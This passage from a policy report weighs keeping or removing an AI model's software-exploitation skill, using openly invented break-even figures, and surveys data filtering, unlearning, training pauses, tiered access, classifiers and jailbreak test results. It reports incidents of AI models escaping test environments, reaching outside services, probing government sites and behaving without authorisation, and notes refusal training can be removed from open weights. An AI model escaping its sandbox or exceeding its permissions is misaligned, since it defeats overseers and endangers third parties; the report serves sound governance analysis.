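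The premise is therefore true of some capabilities and doubtful for others, so a developer should have evidence that a particular capability provides uplift before giving up anything to control it.

### Is it a source of benefit?

Finding flaws has benefits, as Mozilla's experience indicates. Google has also added language models to its fuzzing tools, which test software by feeding it many unusual inputs to see what breaks. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that giving defenders powerful AI often shifts the balance in their favour, because they can search their own systems and fix flaws before attackers find them. If developers made models useless for this work, determined attackers could train their own, and defenders would have nothing comparable.

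Fifteen months later, Rescorla judges that the situation favours attackers and may do so for some time. Attackers have similar tools, so they are likely to find the same flaws as defenders. Software maintainers already complain that different researchers using AI send them reports of the same flaw. Attackers can also exploit a flaw before everyone has installed the repair. Mozilla had early access to Mythos, so its success is weak evidence of how defenders would do if everyone received the model on the same day.

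Defenders may still gain the advantage in the long run. Rescorla describes an argument, which he says may be right, that software contains a finite number of defects, so AI tools should eventually be able to remove them. AI could also rewrite old programs in languages that prevent whole classes of flaw, a job that used to cost too much. Developers of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, used an Anthropic model to rewrite it in such a language in less than two weeks. But engineers can't easily review that much new code, so nobody yet knows how much such rewriting improves security.

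Both premises are true of the invented model's skill at exploiting software, but they aren't enough to decide what to do about it, because the benefit could be much smaller than the harm.

### The break-even point

We can compare the two in the invented example, again using made-up numbers. As in the earlier estimate, 20 break-ins happen each year without the skill (2% of 1,000 attempts), and 50 happen if the developer keeps it without adding safeguards.

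Now suppose that safeguards deny the model's help to a share *s* of the hostile attempts. Those attackers fall back to the 2% success rate, so the number of break-ins is 50 − 30s. Suppose also that defenders use the model to repair their systems, which cuts the success of every attack by a third, with or without the model's help. Keeping the model then results in (2/3)(50 − 30s) break-ins. To find the point at which keeping and removing it are equally good, set this equal to 20:

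(2/3)(50 − 30s) = 20

50 − 30s = 30

s = 2/3

Keeping the model is therefore better than removing it only if safeguards deny help to more than two thirds of hostile attempts. There would be 33 break-ins a year with no safeguards and 13 with perfect ones.

The same calculation works for other values. If the unguarded model multiplies attackers' success by *u*, and defenders use it to cut all success by a fraction *d*, the break-even share is

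s = (u − 1/(1 − d)) / (u − 1)

Here u is 2.5 and d is one third. The formula omits the number of attempts and the cost of a break-in because they are the same whether the developer keeps the skill or removes it. This helps because they were among the least certain figures in the earlier estimates. They must be included if the developer's choice changes them, as in two rows of the table below. Each row changes only one assumption.

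| Assumption changed | Keeping the model is better if safeguards deny help to more than |
|---|---|
| None | 67% of hostile attempts |
| Defenders cut attack success by 10% instead of a third | 93% |
| Defenders cut it by half | 33% |
| Defenders cut it by 60% | 0% |
| The unguarded model leads to 30 break-ins instead of 50 | 0% |
| The unguarded model leads to 80 | 83% |
| A break-in with the model's help costs twice as much as one without | 88% |
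| Keeping the model raises attempts from 1,000 to 1,500 | 100%, so it is never better |
| A fifth of the attackers denied help get equal help elsewhere | 46% |

The first and last rows lead to quite different answers, although only a fifth of the attackers have an alternative. If half of them did, there would be 35 break-ins if the developer removed the skill and 33 if it kept the skill with no safeguards. The decision therefore depends heavily on the premise about other developers. These figures also assume that defenders have no alternative model. If every attacker and every defender could switch to an equally good one, removing the skill would not change the number of break-ins.

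The row for more attempts is probably too pessimistic. It assumes that extra criminals keep coming even when the safeguards turn most of them away, whereas many would presumably give up. An analyst who expected this would let the number of attempts fall as *s* rises.

The size of the defenders' gain also matters a lot, and Rescorla disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about it. Timing may explain part of their disagreement. Suppose repairs take a while to reach hospitals, so the model cuts attacks by only 10% in the first year but by half in the third. Safeguards would then have to stop 93% of hostile attempts in the first year but only 33% in the third. A developer could manage the difficult early period by giving trusted defenders the model some months before anyone else, as Anthropic did with Mozilla.

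The equation treats the safeguards and the defenders' gain as separate, but a strict filter may reduce that gain. Suppose a filter stops 80% of hostile attempts but refuses so many legitimate requests that defenders cut attacks by only a sixth. There would be almost 22 break-ins, so removing the skill would be better. A looser filter that stops 70% of hostile attempts but still lets defenders cut attacks by the full third would result in about 19. Hugging Face had this problem when the safety filters on commercial models blocked its staff from analysing the attack. Developers therefore need to report how much a filter hinders defenders as well as how many attacks it blocks.

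An average can also hide harm to some organisations. The defenders' gain of a third might mean that half of all organisations use the model and cut attacks by two thirds, while the other half don't use it at all. With safeguards that stop 80% of hostile attempts, total break-ins would fall from 20 to about 17. They would fall from 10 to about four among organisations that use the model, but rise from 10 to 13 among the others. The second group would probably include many small clinics, since, as Rescorla points out, many critical systems are underfunded. He suggests that governments help with guidance and funding. Without such help, the developer's decision to keep the model would reduce break-ins at well-funded organisations but increase them at poor ones, even though the total fell.

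The calculation also counts only one benefit, fewer break-ins. If the skill saves programmers time, that is another reason to keep it, but then someone has to decide how many saved hours would justify one more break-in.

### Adaptation and resilience

Some researchers think too much of the discussion is about the model. Bernardi and colleagues distinguish interventions that modify capabilities from adaptation, which reduces the expected harm from a capability that people already have. They divide adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. If a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to a company's staff, avoidance might mean making staff contact details harder to find. Defence might be a tool that warns staff about suspicious emails. As a remedy, the company could keep some false documents on its servers, so that a thief who sells the files can't be sure which are genuine.

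They divide interventions differently from this report's split between upstream and downstream. They count request filters and bans on abusive customers as changes to the capability, because these alter who can use it and how, while this report counts them as downstream safeguards. They use "adaptation" only for the part of the pathway beyond the developer's control.

Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to controls on the model. They concede that adaptation can be slow. Society took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and AI may create problems faster than institutions can respond. They are especially worried about harms that become permanent if nobody stops them early.

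Adaptation lowers the number of break-ins, but it doesn't always favour keeping the model. If ordinary improvements to hospitals' defences halved the number of break-ins whether or not the developer removed the skill, the break-even share would still be two thirds. Only defences that depend on the model count towards the third in the equation. Ordinary defences reduce the harm at stake in the choice, which makes it easier to keep a model for its other benefits.

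Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, which is society's capacity to deal with harm. They oppose what they call nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI. Their examples include licences to build models and techniques that make a model forget dual-use skills. They think such policies concentrate power in a few companies and leave society vulnerable if a model leaks. They would rather strengthen defences at the points of attack, such as email scanning for fraud and screening of orders for biological materials.

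But their case against restricting tools that find software flaws is that the balance between attack and defence tends to favour defenders, and that restriction is counterproductive unless this balance changes. If Rescorla is right that attackers now have the advantage, the balance has changed and their case doesn't apply, at least for now. He still reaches a similar policy, because he thinks restriction won't work when capable open-weight models are already available.

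Narayanan and Kapoor would also object to using the break-even calculation to set policy. In their view, nobody has the comparable past cases or precise model needed to derive probabilities of AI catastrophe, and nobody can reliably quantify the benefits lost to restrictions. People also value outcomes differently, and a government that limits freedom needs a justification that those who disagree could accept. They recommend policies that would help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong.

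These are good reasons not to treat two thirds as a target, but weaker reasons not to do the calculation. The table lets us check how a policy fares when an assumption fails, and it reveals assumptions that would otherwise go unstated. The claim that defenders benefit more than attackers, for example, is about quantities even if nobody attaches numbers to it.

### When harm may have no limit

Other critics worry that weighing benefits against risks understates the worst outcomes. Collman and colleagues point out that most projects have bounded results. A bridge collapse may kill people, but it won't kill a billion. Developers of advanced AI don't know the bounds on the results of their work, and some of them talk of human extinction. Collman and colleagues suspect that the risk is unacceptable regardless of the benefits.

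In its strictest form, this view rules out weighing benefits against risks, because if a possible loss has no upper limit, any chance of it outweighs every finite benefit. But the same reasoning applies to almost any choice. Removing a defensive tool might also have a tiny chance of leading to disaster, and if both options have an infinite expected loss, the calculation can't show which is better. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that cost-benefit analysis with infinities tends to lead to absurd conclusions.

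Collman and colleagues want companies to halt any approach whose estimated risk exceeds its expected benefits. This involves weighing the two, so their view is not the strict one. They criticize Anthropic because, as far as they knew, it had not published such a comparison for its own work.

Irreversibility is a better reason than infinite severity for treating some harms differently. The break-even calculation suits decisions that people can correct. If the developer expects 17 break-ins and there are 40, it can tighten the filter or withdraw the model. But if it has published the weights, it can't recall the copies that other people hold. Withdrawing a model also wouldn't end a pandemic that the model had helped someone start. For harms like these, a sensible approach is to set a limit on their probability first, then weigh benefits only among the options within that limit.

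*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion. The memo reports on an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative meeting of experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. It proposes sorting AI systems into tiers by expected harm and deciding in advance which measures each tier requires. The memo says attackers can currently remove or get round these measures. While that remains true, extremely capable systems may belong in an unacceptable tier whatever measures the developer applies, in which case they should not be deployed until the measures are harder to defeat.

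### Benefits are hard to measure

The experts at the Oxford meeting also thought the decision should take benefits into account. Caputo and colleagues suggest that an assessor might first assign a system to a tier and then consider whether its benefits justify releasing it despite a high risk. But they had not yet found a good way to make the comparison. Benefits are often spread thinly over many people and hard to predict. AI will probably contribute to medical breakthroughs, for example, but it is hard to estimate how likely a particular system is to help cure cancer. Even a measurable benefit, such as a rise in national income, may be hard to weigh against a harm such as lives lost in a terrorist attack.

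For now, they recommend that assessors concentrate on harm. In practice this favours restriction, because unmeasured benefits get no weight. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that nobody can reliably measure the forgone benefits, but they treat this as one reason to distrust the calculations used to justify restrictions. The two positions differ over who bears the burden of proof when evidence is missing. It seems reasonable to put that burden on whoever wants to release a capability if the harm could be irreversible, and on whoever wants to remove it if people could correct a mistake within months.

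The invented model is an easy case in one respect, because its main benefit and main harm are both measured in break-ins. The developer could replace the guess of one third with evidence by asking defenders how many flaws they repaired with the model's help, how long the repairs took to reach hospitals, and how many of those flaws attackers had already used.

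## Reducing a dangerous capability at its source

The break-even calculation included only two choices for the developer, keeping the skill or removing it, and assumed that removal would take it from both attackers and defenders. Developers can also choose not to train a model, or delay training it. They can leave material out of its training data, suppress knowledge after training, build a narrower system, or keep the finished model to themselves.

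The argument for downstream safeguards depends on two premises, that nobody can cleanly separate the harmful part of a capability from the useful part and that others will soon have the capability anyway. The evidence on these upstream measures is also a test of both premises.

In the example, whose numbers are all invented, removing the whole skill results in 20 break-ins a year. If the developer could remove only what helps attackers, defenders would still use the model to cut attacks by a third, leaving about 13 break-ins. Separating the two uses could therefore prevent up to seven more break-ins a year than removing the whole skill. A crude measure that took away half of the attackers' advantage and half of the defenders' gain would leave about 29, only slightly fewer than the 33 that result from keeping the skill without safeguards.

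### Not training the model, or training it later

If nobody trains a model, its dangerous capabilities never exist, but people also go without everything else the model would have done, from writing letters to helping with research. A pause in training has the same drawback while it lasts, and it does nothing about models already in use.

A pause has failed if the developer resumes training with the same hazard and the same safeguards. The developer can guard against this by writing down, before the pause, what has to change for training to resume.

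OpenAI paused training twice in 2026. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported the first pause in August, after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, which led to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI also moved resources to safety work.

The second pause began in September. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the trigger was an agent that reached an outside chatbot when it was supposed to be training without internet access. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* gives a different trigger in its title. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on October 1, 11 days after it stopped.

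OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments to test its repairs. It had kept a few outside connections for purposes such as logging, and the agents found flaws in almost every service that provided these connections. The company fixed the flaws and now trains its most capable models without internet access, on stored copies of web pages. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* adds that this will continue until better safeguards justify a connection, but that OpenAI hasn't explained what those safeguards would be.

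The reported changes were to the models' surroundings and monitoring, not to the models' ability to break out. OpenAI's decision to stop was an upstream measure, but the company used the time to improve its downstream safeguards.

Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large collection of text. Anthropic says no incident prompted the delay. It wants the time to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, which is how closely its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects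 and has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. In early December 2026, pretraining had not yet started, and Anthropic was still selling its existing models.

Outsiders can't easily check a delay like this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. It also mentions that Anthropic told investors about a delay of more than a month in an October filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The delay is therefore probably real, but outsiders have only the company's word for its length and results. Independent evaluators inside the company could check both, if Anthropic let them publish what they found. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has begun working with such evaluators.

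### Filtering the training data

A model learns most of its virology from documents about viruses. If the developer removes the dangerous documents before training, the model should not learn what they contain, so even a clever user could not extract it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (weights) and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers trained one model on unfiltered data and removed text related to dual-use biology from the training data for the others.

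Their filter had two stages. The first flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list, such as "pathogen", and passed the rest, about 92% of the main collection. The second stage was a small language model, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, that classified flagged documents by whether they were really close to the dangerous topics. The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so they dropped every flagged document from the main collection. They used the second stage only for one model's final phase of training, to keep harmless documents that the first stage had flagged. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

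The usual test of the models' knowledge, WMDP-Bio, consists of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to bioweapons but harmless in itself. Each question has four options, so random guessing should get 25% right, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer got 46%. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second test in which the model never saw the options side by side.

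On the second test, the filtered models did no better than chance. In subjects other than biology, they did about as well as the unfiltered model. The filtered models were also resistant to further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text the researchers had removed. This resistance lasted more than ten times as long as that of models protected by methods applied after training.

Filtering failed when the filtered models were given a passage that contained the answer, because they could then answer well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of safety research, raises the same problem for models that can search the internet. O'Brien and colleagues argue that people who can find the right passage with a search tool could read it themselves, so the model gives them little uplift. This argument, like Narayanan and Kapoor's about bioweapons information, is weaker for a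 model that can read three hundred papers and combine them.

The same weakness can be useful when the developer runs the model on its own computers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could keep the sensitive material in a separate database and connect the model to it only for trusted users. That would give a vaccine laboratory the knowledge without giving it to an anonymous customer. This arrangement comes close to the clean separation that the third premise rules out.

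The experiment has limits. The models were small, and the researchers stopped training when the unfiltered one reached 50% on the original test, so filtering had little knowledge to keep out. The test also measures knowledge of facts rather than the ability to do laboratory work.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, studied how the effects of filtering training data change as models grow. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, since a long article on vaccine design may contain only one paragraph that could help a terrorist. Removing tokens reduced medical ability as much as removing documents did, with less damage to other abilities.

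Filtering worked better as the models grew, and the largest was apparently more than a hundred times the scale of the smallest. For the largest, they report a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" in medicine, meaning that the filtered model was about as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering also worked despite mistakes in the labels, provided there was enough computing power for training, which is encouraging because nobody can label a collection of this size perfectly.

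Commercial developers have published much less about filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found that several had mentioned filtering harmful content, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for personal data and sexual content, and leaves filters for specific harms to future work. The public evidence that filtering works therefore comes from experiments, and little public evidence shows how much companies use it against dangerous capabilities.

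A developer finds out only after training whether a filter has failed, and correcting the data then means training again from the start. It needs to test what the model can do from memory, with relevant documents supplied, and after further training, because a model can pass one of these tests and fail another. The developer must also know before training what to filter, so filtering comes too late for a model that turns out to have a dangerous skill nobody expected.

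### Removing knowledge after training

In that situation, the developer can use unlearning, which adjusts a finished model so that it can no longer use certain knowledge. One method, circuit breaking, uses harmless and dangerous text together. It trains the model to keep its internal activity unchanged on the harmless text, while pushing that activity away from its original pattern on the dangerous text so that the model can't use the dangerous knowledge.

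O'Brien and colleagues compared circuit breaking with filtering on the same models.

| Test | Filtering | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions from memory | better than no protection | slightly better than filtering |
| Questions without the options side by side | about chance | slightly worse than filtering |
| After further training on unrelated text | no change | protection soon lost |
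| After further training on related text | lasts longest | gives way much sooner |
| With the answer in a supplied passage | fails | resists |

The third row is the most worrying for unlearning. The unrelated text was from Wikipedia, so a company that retrained an unlearned model on its own manuals might restore dangerous knowledge without meaning to or noticing. Unlearning seems to hide knowledge more than delete it, which would explain why the knowledge comes back so easily.

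The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, similarly reports that the best unlearning methods withstand only several hundred steps of hostile retraining, and calls for better ones. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues withstood 10,000 steps, though attacks in different experiments are hard to compare.

Unlearning is still useful because the two methods have different weaknesses. Models with both were harder to attack in several ways than models with only one. But none of the combinations withstood an attacker who used more than one approach at a time.

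Useful abilities declined only slightly in this experiment, but O'Brien and colleagues warn that other unlearning methods can have serious side effects. The main danger is that a developer tests the model right after unlearning, finds the knowledge gone, and releases weights that other people will change in ways that may restore it. For a model whose weights will be public, the relevant test is one run after a determined attempt to restore the knowledge.

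### Why programming is harder to filter than virology

Dangerous virology is a good candidate for filtering out of training data because the documents use recognisable words, they make up a small part of all text, and a model can do nearly everything else without them.

A model can learn to exploit software from any large collection of code, manuals and bug reports, because finding a flaw takes the same skills as fixing an ordinary bug. Both require reading a program, working out what it will do with input nobody planned for, and noticing where that differs from what the programmer intended.

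A developer could remove hacking tutorials and published attack code from a model's training data. The model would then know fewer specific techniques, but it might still be able to work them out by reasoning. To go further, the developer would have to remove explanations of common programming errors and how to avoid them. The resulting model would probably write software with more flaws for attackers to find.

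Some hacking skill comes from reinforcement learning rather than from documents. In this stage, a model practises tasks and receives a higher score for better results. A developer can leave out hacking exercises, but a model that practises repairing programs also gets better at seeing how they break.

A model that could find flaws but not exploit them would be less useful to defenders. Mozilla needed a list of flaws in Firefox and didn't want to attack anyone, but defenders often write attack code too, to prove that a flaw is real or that a repair works. A model that could only point to suspicious lines of code would give them a longer list with more false alarms.

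Neither of the two filtering experiments tried to remove a general skill. Even medicine, the broader target, is largely a body of knowledge. The Singapore Consensus says researchers don't yet know which types of capability they can limit by curating data.

The third premise is therefore too strong for narrow factual knowledge, where filtering removes a good deal of the harm with little downside. It seems right for software exploitation, but that conclusion rests on an argument about how models learn, and an experiment on filtering code could change it.

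### Building narrower systems

A developer can build a system that doesn't need a dangerous skill instead of removing that skill from a general model. The hospital in the running example mainly wants to know which of its servers are out of date. A small program that compares version numbers with a list of known flaws can identify them, and a thief who stole it would gain almost nothing.

This program is less versatile than a general model. It can't find a flaw that isn't on the list, explain a strange entry in a log, or help with an unrelated problem. An organisation with twenty different problems needs twenty systems, and many will prefer one general model that handles them all.

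A product sold for a narrow purpose can still have broad capabilities. If the hospital's tool is a general model instructed to discuss only software updates, the instructions don't remove the hazard, and the developer should test the model without them. The system can also gain capabilities after delivery, for example when someone connects it to the internet. Narrow design suits buyers who know exactly what they need, but it does little about the general models that other companies still sell.

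### Withholding the model

A developer that has trained a dangerous model can still choose whether to publish the weights, run the model on its own computers for customers, or release nothing. It can't undo publication. The other two options allow it to restrict access, which is a downstream safeguard.

Withholding a model leaves its capability intact for the company but denies it to everyone else. When the weights are not released, the loss includes independent research and small firms' ability to adapt the model without permission. If nobody outside the company can use the model at all, the loss may also include scientific results. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the best-known open problems in mathematics, with the help of a research version of Claude.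 Two communities that check proofs by computer said they had verified it.

OpenAI made the clearest decision of this kind in 2026. On September 28 it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The problem was unauthorised behaviour, which OpenAI said it had to weigh against the model's capability.

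Seven weeks later, on November 17, the company released GPT-6.2 Astra and a more economical model, GPT-6.2 Sol. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rates both as Critical for cybersecurity, the level above High, and as High for biological and chemical capabilities. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra did not keep a Critical hacking capability from customers for long. It may have withheld a model that was more likely to exceed its instructions, which was the reason given for shelving it, but capability ratings can't show whether it did.

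Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic also held back its Mythos model from February to June, probably giving up much of a several-month lead. It also reports that Anthropic was withholding some newer models from general release until its misuse filters improved. Anthropic still released new versions of two models in November.

More such decisions may follow. On November 24, Exame summarised an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that staff at both companies found some unreleased models more capable and harder to control. Some of these models might never reach the public. Options under discussion included keeping future models inside the laboratories and no longer training more advanced ones. Neither company had announced a general halt.

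A model can cause harm even if its developer doesn't release it. The Hugging Face break-in came mostly from a model that OpenAI never meant to release. Anthropic told Axios that an unreleased system still carries risks. A thief could copy the weights, so Anthropic's restricted computing clusters matter to its release decisions. Withholding a model fails if it causes harm from inside the company, someone steals it, or another developer offers the same capability. The company has some control over the first two.

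### How soon others have the capability

The fourth premise is about the third kind of failure. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best models. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimated the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months. A year earlier, O'Brien and colleagues had cited estimates of six to twelve months. The gap may have narrowed, but the trend is uncertain because these studies measure different things.

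A more recent estimate compares countries rather than open and closed models. Mathur reports that, at the end of November, Amodei thought Chinese models were generally six to twelve months behind American ones, while the leading US companies were often only a few months apart.

An average lag is only a rough guide to any one capability. Attackers might get a particular skill sooner if someone stole the weights, or later if the developers of open models filtered it out. The estimates also assume that companies will keep publishing their weights. Even so, anyone planning to release a model in late 2026 can expect models with equal hacking skill to be freely available within a year, and possibly by spring 2027.

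In the invented example, the unguarded model adds 30 break-ins a year, leaving aside what defenders gain from it. A developer that withholds it for four months, until an equal open model appears, prevents 10 break-ins. If the open model takes seven months to appear, the developer prevents 17 or 18. Once the open model is available, break-ins occur at the same rate as if the developer had released its own model on the first day.

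A delay can also reduce break-ins after it ends if someone uses the time. Suppose software companies spend the four months repairing flaws, and the repairs cut the success rate of all later attacks by a tenth, from 50 break-ins a year to 45. After two years, the repairs would have prevented 10 break-ins, as many as the delay itself. The yearly reduction would shrink once the companies would have made the same repairs anyway. These figures are made up too, but they show why a developer should decide what a delay is for before announcing it.

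A delay helps less against a harm like a pandemic. If the danger is the same every year, a four-month delay removes only a thirtieth of ten years' exposure. Filtering would do more, provided the developers of open models also did it, because it could keep the knowledge out of models that attackers can download.

The argument over pauses depends on how much time safety work needs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. In November he still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that companies can build it safely. He considers six weeks a substantial amount of time when rivals are only months behind.

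Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed, he would resume as slowly as the competition allowed.

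Lifland is mainly concerned with keeping superintelligent AI under control, which he doesn't expect anyone to work out within a year or two. If he is right, a six-week delay is worth little except as a signal. A few months could make a real difference for the hospital break-in, where the work is finding flaws and installing repairs. The fourth premise is mostly true over a year but mostly false over a few weeks, so an upstream delay is most useful when there is a specific repair to finish before other developers catch up.

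## Placing safeguards once the capability exists

Suppose the developer finishes its repairs and releases the hypothetical model with its skill at exploiting software intact. Only downstream safeguards can now protect the hospital's patients from an attacker who uses that skill. The developer runs some of these safeguards, and the hospital, its suppliers and public authorities run the rest. The table covers the chain of events from the attacker's first contact with the model to the months after the break-in.

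| Safeguard | Who controls it | Acts before or after the break-in | If the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks and tiered access | developer | before | disappears |
| Refusals trained into the model | developer | before | remains, but others can train it away |
| Classifiers on requests and answers | developer | before | disappears |
| Monitoring of accounts | developer | mostly before | disappears |
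| Software updates | hospital and its suppliers | before | remains |
| Alarm and incident response | hospital | after | remains |
| Backups and paper procedures | hospital | after | remains |
| Insurance and compensation | insurers, courts, governments | after | remains |

Three of the developer's four safeguards run on its own computers, so they don't apply to attackers who have the weights. The fourth, training the model to refuse requests, is part of the weights, but Bernardi and colleagues point out that a small team with the weights can remove this training cheaply. Some developers also leave safeguards out on purpose. The French company Mistral released some models without them so that users could test and refine their own moderation.

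In the example, whose numbers are invented, safeguards would deny help to almost no hostile attempts if the weights were published. There would then be 33 break-ins a year even with defenders using the model, compared with 20 if nobody had the skill.

### Identity checks and tiered access

With tiered access, a developer applies different safeguards to customers depending on who they are and what work they do. Anthropic sells a single model this way under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights according to their *System Card* (2026). Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which has extra safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and Anthropic gives direct access only to people and organisations it has vetted. At the launch in September, life scientists could apply for access to Mythos 5.1, and security professionals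 would be able to later.

Anthropic also sells this capability in a narrower form through Claude Security, a product that runs on Mythos 5.1. It scans a customer's code for flaws and suggests repairs for a person to review. Any customer on the Enterprise plan can use it, so a software supplier can get the repairs without direct access to the less restricted model.

Security workers who want looser safeguards apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic asks for details of the applicant and their organisation, a description of their security work, and a signed statement about their own security controls. Researchers and volunteer maintainers who apply as individuals can get only the tier for defensive work. Anthropic generally requires participants to let it retain their data so that it can watch for misuse.

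OpenAI started a similar scheme in February 2026 and by April was expanding it to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders*. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* describes two further tiers for approved defenders. OpenAI recommends Daybreak Blue to most of them. This tier offers general-purpose models with safeguards adjusted for authorised defensive work.

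GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI limited the model's strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to give Daybreak Blue customers access later. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the testers included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but the company declined to name them. The version for everyone else reviews code for security and writes patches, but refuses to write a proof-of-concept exploit, which is attack code that shows a flaw is real (Campus Technology, *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold*, 2026).

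An identity check works best against an attacker who can't pass for a security professional. It is less effective against one who steals a real professional's password, or a vetted employee who turns to crime. It also favours defenders with the time and paperwork to apply. A clinic with one part-time technician probably won't apply, and such clinics were already among the organisations that lost out when only half of defenders used the model.

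### Refusals and classifiers

A refusal comes from the model itself, which its developer has trained to decline certain requests. A classifier is a separate check that screens the conversation and can block it regardless of what the model would have done.

Fable 5.1 has a two-stage classifier for cybersecurity. A probe reads the model's internal activity in every conversation and flags conversations related to cybersecurity. These go to a second language model, and the decision to block combines that model's judgement with the probe's result. Running the second model on every conversation would presumably be slow and expensive.

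IT Brief New Zealand reports that Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Its classifier is meant to block the first two for ordinary users. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for flaws in source code but not in the compiled programs that customers install, because Anthropic considers searching compiled programs more often an attacker's technique.

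This rule partly addresses the premise that nobody can separate a skill's harmful uses from its useful ones. It leaves the skill intact and separates users by the material they have. This separation is imperfect because attackers can also read open-source code. A hospital that bought its records system probably has only the compiled version, so it would depend on the supplier to look for flaws.

When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5.1 usually passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 does, because the classifiers fired consistently on all the cyber capability tests it ran. This conclusion may not hold for finding flaws in source code, which the rules now allow.

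The fallback also means that a redirected attacker still gets some help. If the older model raises the success rate from 2% to 3% and the new one raises it to 5%, an attacker whom the filter redirects loses only two thirds of the new model's advantage. Redirecting 80% of hostile attempts would therefore prevent as many break-ins as denying all help to 53%. But if the older model stays on sale anyway, redirected attackers could have used it without the new release, so the new model adds no harm through them.

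### How well they work

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a fixed set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests try to trick the model into giving harmful help, and they cover the model alone, without classifiers. Attacker models designed the prompts to defeat earlier OpenAI models, which makes the test hard but also makes the older models look worse than they would on ordinary traffic.

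Attackers can try more than once, so a model with a refusal rate of 91.5% may stop fewer than 91.5% of them. If every request had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who made ten requests would have a 59% chance of at least one success. Real requests are not independent, and repeated failures give the developer more chances to notice the account. OpenAI's second kind of test is closer to what an analyst needs, because the model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of a set number of attempts.

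Anthropic hired outside testers to attack Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. It got partial results in some sessions, but no complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone and no method that worked across all tasks. Gray Swan's automated attacker asked 200 harmful or dual-use questions and got useful information on two. The Hacker News (2026) reports that one outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques on the earlier Fable 5, and the model complied with none of the harmful single requests.

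These results are encouraging, though Anthropic selected and published them and doesn't expect its classifiers to be perfectly robust. They also don't measure *s* in the break-even calculation, the share of hostile attempts denied the model's help. A tester's 6,500 requests aren't a sample of what criminals would send, and a criminal may need only one answer. Nobody has published an estimate of *s* for either company's model.

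### Legitimate requests that safeguards block

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* says Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News points out that this figure includes correct blocks, so it is an upper limit on how often the safeguards disrupted sessions, not a rate of mistakes.

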